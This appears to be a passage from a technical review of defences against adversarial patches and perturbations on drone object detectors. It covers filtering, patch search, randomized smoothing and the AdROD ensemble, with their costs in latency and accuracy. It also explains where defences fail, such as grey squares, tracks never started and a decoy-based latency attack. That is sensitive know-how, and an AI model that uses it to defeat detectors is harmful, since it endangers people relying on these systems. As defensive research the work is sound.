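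The accuracy results include aerial photographs, though the task was to classify whole scenes. An undefended classifier scored 87.1 percent on clean images and zero under PGD. VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD to 63.0 percent but lowered it on clean images to 70.9 percent, a large loss of about 16 points.

On the face photographs, VisionGuard kept 78.4 percent accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 55.7 percent for standard diffusion. Pikoulis and colleagues say this is because VisionGuard's deterministic steps mask the gradients. As with quantization, gradient masking is a reason to distrust the higher score.

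GuardAI's lighter filter, LightPure, doesn't use diffusion. It alternates between reducing fine detail in the image and restoring it with a small neural network, and it adds less than 0.5 percent to the parameters of the driving network it protects. It runs at 17 frames per second (59 milliseconds per frame), though the text doesn't specify the device. The driving network marks lanes and drivable road, so these results don't cover detection. *LightPure* (2024) describes a different system with the same name, which uses diffusion, and reports real-time purification on a Jetson Orin Nano. Its illustrated examples are CIFAR-10 images, which have 400 times fewer pixels than a 640-by-640 frame.

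### Searching each frame for a patch

A patch takes up only part of the image, so a defence can try to find it and leave the rest alone. PatchBlock, from Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, does this in four steps:

1. It cuts the image into windows about 50 pixels wide.
2. It measures how strongly the pixel values in each window depend on those in neighbouring windows. Patches tend to give unusual values.
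3. It picks out the most unusual windows with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates rare items from common ones in a few splits.
4. It rebuilds those windows from their main components only, which weakens the pattern.

In a test with YOLOv4 on 416-pixel photographs of people, a printed-style patch lowered average precision to 14.28 percent, and PatchBlock restored it to 92.86 percent. These figures match 2 and 13 correct answers out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The paper's threat model includes an attacker who knows the defence, but the experiments use existing patches not designed to beat it.

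The search took 0.78 seconds per image on a Jetson Orin and 1.38 seconds on an Orin Nano. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that throughput doesn't suffer, because the search runs on the CPU while the detector runs on the GPU, but this holds only if the CPU keeps up. At 1.38 seconds per image, the system processes less than one frame per second, and the drone has flown 21 metres by the time the result arrives. Searching four images at once in the same time would raise that to only about three frames per second. Older methods are slower. On smaller images, PatchBlock took 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.43 for ODDR and 1.13 for Jedi, which looks for areas with unusually high entropy.

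Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a neural network to mark the patch and then removes it. In *AdROD*'s measurements, it took roughly 80 milliseconds, 5.6 times as long as the detector alone. That is much faster than PatchBlock but still more than twice the time available per frame.

Searching for a patch also has limits that faster hardware won't fix. GuardAI attacked a YOLOv5 detector by pasting squares onto objects in VisDrone aerial images. Plain grey squares of 64 by 64 pixels succeeded 58 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for squares of random pixels, and a grey square has no strange texture for a defence to find. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection* (Lei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median object in VisDrone's validation images is only about 23 pixels across, so a square of that size would cover most objects completely, and removing it could not bring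 them back.

### Masked copies and noisy copies

A defence can also run the detector on many altered copies of the same frame. ObjectSeeker masks a different part of the image in each copy, so that the detector may find the hidden object again when a mask covers the patch. This took 96.6 times as long as running the detector once, or about 1.4 seconds per frame on the AGX Xavier.

Randomized smoothing, the certification method mentioned earlier, adds random noise to each copy. For detectors, the software can then take the median of each box coordinate over all the copies. An attack can't move that median far, because the noise makes the clean and attacked copies overlap. If σ is the strength of the noise and ‖δ‖ is the total size of the attacker's change, then

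$$h_{\Phi(-\|\delta\|/\sigma)}(x)\ \le\ h_{0.5}(x+\delta)\ \le\ h_{\Phi(\|\delta\|/\sigma)}(x).$$

Here h_p(x) is the value below which a share p of the coordinates fall, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the attack is half as large as σ, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the coordinates the detector predicts for the clean image with only noise added.

Estimating those percentiles reliably takes many copies. *Detection as Regression* (2020) used 2,000 per image. YOLO26n takes 3.80 milliseconds at INT8 on an Orin Nano Super, so 2,000 runs would take 7.6 seconds, during which the drone would fly 114 metres. Only eight runs fit in the frame budget, far too few for a useful guarantee. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives 100,000 or more samples as typical for large guaranteed regions, and 100,000 runs would take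 over six minutes per frame.

Smoothing also lowered YOLOv3's clean accuracy from 48.7 to 31.9 mAP50, and it guaranteed a score of only 4.2 under attack. The real robustness may be much higher than the guarantee, since the only attack tested in *Detection as Regression* lowered recall by just 1.1 percent. Like the certificates described earlier, this guarantee doesn't cover printed patches.

### AdROD's ten detectors from one

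Several different detectors are harder to fool than one, but a drone has little room to store them and an attacker who captures it gets them all. AdROD generates new detectors in flight from a single YOLO-small model. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. A standard hypernetwork for YOLO-small needs 635 million parameters. AdROD keeps the original weights Θ of each layer and generates only a small correction:

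$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

If the layer has b by a weights, B has b rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and a columns. For a layer of 256 by 1,152 weights, B and A together hold 5,632 numbers, compared with 294,912 for a full replacement. This reduces the generator, which turns fresh random numbers into a new detector, to about 10 million parameters.

The training images are all clean. Training lowers the average detection loss over K generated detectors and penalizes similarity between them:

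$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_{\text{det},k} + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n}\gamma_n^2,$$

where γ_n is the average correlation between the detectors' weights in layer n, N is the number of layers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The same random numbers also decide how the software shuffles the pixels inside every 4-by-4 block of the image. Each detector learns to read images shuffled in its own way, so the same patch affects each one differently. Against a patch on a stop sign, varied weights alone left the attack succeeding in 61.3 percent of frames and shuffling alone left 49.8 percent. Together they reduced it to 19.5.

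Accepting every box from every detector produced many false alarms and lowered the score on clean images from 56.2 to 42.4 mAP50. AdROD therefore keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, plus the ten weaker candidates on which the detectors disagree most. It uses disagreement because a patch seldom fools all the detectors equally, whereas an ordinary false alarm tends to appear in most of them. After merging these boxes with the original detector's, AdROD scores 54.1 mAP50 on clean images.

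The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of frames in which the detector missed the object, gave it the wrong class or placed the box badly. The attacker optimized each patch against the undefended detector. The AT model was trained on patched stop signs.

| Target and patch | None | JPEG | SAC | Jedi | ObjectSeeker | AT | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, standard | 72.8 | 75.1 | 72.8 | 65.5 | 65.1 | 19.0 | 19.5 |
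| Stop sign, smooth | 37.5 | 36.0 | 37.5 | 48.3 | 28.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Person, square | 58.7 | 56.7 | 12.4 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 64.6 | 8.8 |
| Person, rectangle | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 67.6 | 17.2 |
| Traffic light, wide | 72.9 | 76.5 | 13.1 | 54.7 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 20.2 |
| Car, fixed position | 91.3 | 89.5 | 64.4 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 61.4 | 24.7 |

AdROD was the only defence that helped a lot in every row. SAC beat it on traffic lights but made no difference on stop signs, presumably because it never detected those patches. AT did slightly better than AdROD on stop signs, which it was trained for, but did not help with people. For a drone that looks for three kinds of vehicle, though, a developer could train the detector on patched vehicles, and AT would then not lower the frame rate in flight. AdROD's advantage is largest when the attacker's target is unknown.

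*AdROD* assumes that the attacker can place patterns in the scene but can't alter the camera stream. In the stricter tests, the attacker also has the original weights, the generator and the rules for combining boxes, and lacks only the random numbers drawn in flight. These tests closely match what an attacker could learn from a captured drone, provided that every drone draws fresh random numbers. If the seed were stored on the module, the attacker could use it to recreate the detectors.

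Under these conditions, the best patch against stop signs, optimized against two generated detectors at a time, succeeded in 25.7 percent of frames, up from 19.5. Optimizing against ten at a time lowered success to 15.3 percent, and success against the undefended detector fell from 62.1 to 22.2 percent. Attacking more models at once normally helps a patch transfer, so the optimization may have stopped too early. An attacker with a captured drone and a few weeks to work on it might do better.

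The ensemble defence takes 13.1 times as long as one ordinary detector run. That total covers ten detectors and the final merge. Generating one detector, shuffling the image and running the detector take 1.148 times as long as an ordinary run. On the AGX Xavier, YOLO-small falls from 66.9 frames per second to 5.4, or from 15 milliseconds per frame to 185. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 0.2 metres per frame without the ensemble and 2.8 metres with it. If the same ratio held for YOLO26s at 5 watts, each frame would take about 350 milliseconds, and the drone would fly more than 5 metres in that time.

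### Starting the ensemble only when an object vanishes

AdROD also has an on-demand mode, which runs the original detector alone until something suspicious happens:

1. A Kalman filter tracks each object and predicts its next position and size from its recent motion.
2. If an object vanishes without shrinking first, the software puts it on a watch list and keeps predicting where it should be.
3. After three missed frames, the software runs generated detectors one at a time. It accepts only boxes that match a predicted position, and it stops once it has found every object on the list.
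4. If it keeps finding nothing, it issues a warning and switches the ensemble off.

Without an attack, this takes only 1.03 times as long as the detector alone. During an attack it averaged 5.08 times, or 13.9 frames per second, which works out at between three and four extra detectors and 1.1 metres flown per frame. (The paper prints 68.7 frames per second for the idle mode, which is faster than the undefended detector's 66.9. Its other figures imply that the undefended rate was nearer 71.)

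The on-demand mode worked well in an outdoor test in which a camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch from 20 metres away. The patch fooled the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres from the sign. Over the whole approach, it succeeded in 5.8 percent of frames against the on-demand mode and 2.5 percent against the full ensemble. In a separate vehicle test with a wide-angle camera, where the sign looked smaller, these rates rose to about 34 percent and 22–31 percent respectively. Objects seen from a drone are usually smaller still, and shuffling 4-by-4 blocks removes much of the detail from a car only 25 pixels long.

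The outdoor test also shows why an object hidden from the first frame is a problem. At 20 to 12 metres the camera couldn't resolve the pattern, so the detector found the sign and the tracker had time to start a track. A drone diving towards a vehicle might get the same early detection, but one flying level at low altitude might not, because the vehicle enters the edge of the picture at nearly its full size and the patch can work immediately. Without a track, there is no disappearance to trigger the ensemble. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) recommends checks across frames for aerial video, but it also finds that patches on a vehicle stay effective because the camera sees them consistently, so a sudden disappearance may never occur.

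*AdROD* acknowledges this weakness and suggests running the ensemble at regular intervals as a fallback. One full check per second would take about 185 milliseconds of each second on the AGX Xavier. From 100 metres up, the 60-degree camera described earlier covers about 65 metres of ground along the flight path if the picture is 16:9. A parked vehicle would then stay in view for about 4 seconds and get about four checks. From 20 metres up, it would stay in view for less than one second and could pass between checks.

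False triggers can drain the budget, and they are likely to be more common from the air. Objects in drone video vanish behind trees, and compact detectors often miss small ones. Suppose the drone tracks 70 objects, about the average number in a VisDrone validation image, and the detector misses each one in 10 percent of frames at random. The chance that a given object starts a run of three misses in a particular frame is

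$$0.9 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0009,$$

so 70 objects would trigger the ensemble about 1.9 times per second at 30 frames per second. Real misses tend to come in runs, which would make this worse.

A false trigger also takes the most computation, because the software stops early only if it finds the missing object. When there is nothing to find, it runs all ten detectors on every frame until it gives up. An attacker could use this for a latency attack by showing the drone a decoy and then covering it. Waiting for more missed frames reduces false triggers but delays the response. In the outdoor test, waiting five frames raised the attack's success rate from 5.8 to 7.9 percent. A developer could also limit how many extra detectors run per second, as with boxes or tracks, but some hidden objects would then stay hidden.

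The delay matters more at higher speeds. In a driving simulator, the full ensemble never missed a stop sign at speeds up to 40 kilometres per hour. The on-demand mode occasionally missed one at 40 kilometres per hour, and did so more often when the detector ran only 5 to 10 times per second. A drone flying at 15 metres per second is faster than that, at 54 kilometres per hour.

### What a fast detector leaves out

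Even before a defence is added, a compact detector lacks some protection because its finest grid usually has only one cell for every 8 pixels. Lei and colleagues added a grid with one cell for every 4 pixels to YOLOX-Nano, a detector with 0.9 million parameters. On VisDrone, average precision for small objects rose by 31 percent, though only from 2.95 to 3.87 points. Time per image rose from 5.4 to 7.6 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and peak memory by 76 percent. They didn't test any attacks. The extra detail should help the detector recognize a vehicle, but it would also preserve more of an attacker's pattern.

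A second camera can provide detections that don't depend on the same pixels. GuardAI combined YOLOv10 detectors for visible light and infrared, using the infrared box wherever their boxes overlapped by more than half. On drone images of vehicles, Savva and colleagues report that this raised mean average precision from 39.9 to 53.3 on clean images and from 16.2 to 20.9 under random noise. They didn't test an optimized attack, and a warm patch might fool the infrared detector too. On the 5-watt set-up, a second YOLO26n would take 15.6 of the 15.7 milliseconds left in each frame, leaving almost no time to prepare its images.

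The table lists what developers commonly leave out to save time and how much putting it back would slow the system. Figures marked "about" are converted from the published multiples.

| Left out for speed | Example | Cost of adding it | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input resolution | 1,280-pixel images in place of 640 | Four times as many pixels; no time measured | – |
| Fine detection grid | Extra grid in YOLOX-Nano | 2.2 ms per image | RTX 5060 Ti (desktop) |
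| Filtering | LGS | About 1.4 ms, and 9 points of clean mAP50 | AGX Xavier |
| Filtering | Distilled VisionGuard | 137 ms for a 32-pixel image | Xavier NX |
| Patch search | PatchBlock | 1,384 ms for a 416-pixel image | Orin Nano |
| Second opinions | AdROD with ten detectors | About 170 ms per frame | AGX Xavier |
| Second opinions | Infrared camera and detector | No time measured | – |
| Checks across frames | AdROD's tracker, no attack | About 0.4 ms per frame | AGX Xavier |
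| Checks across frames | AdROD on demand, under attack | About 58 ms per frame on average | AGX Xavier |
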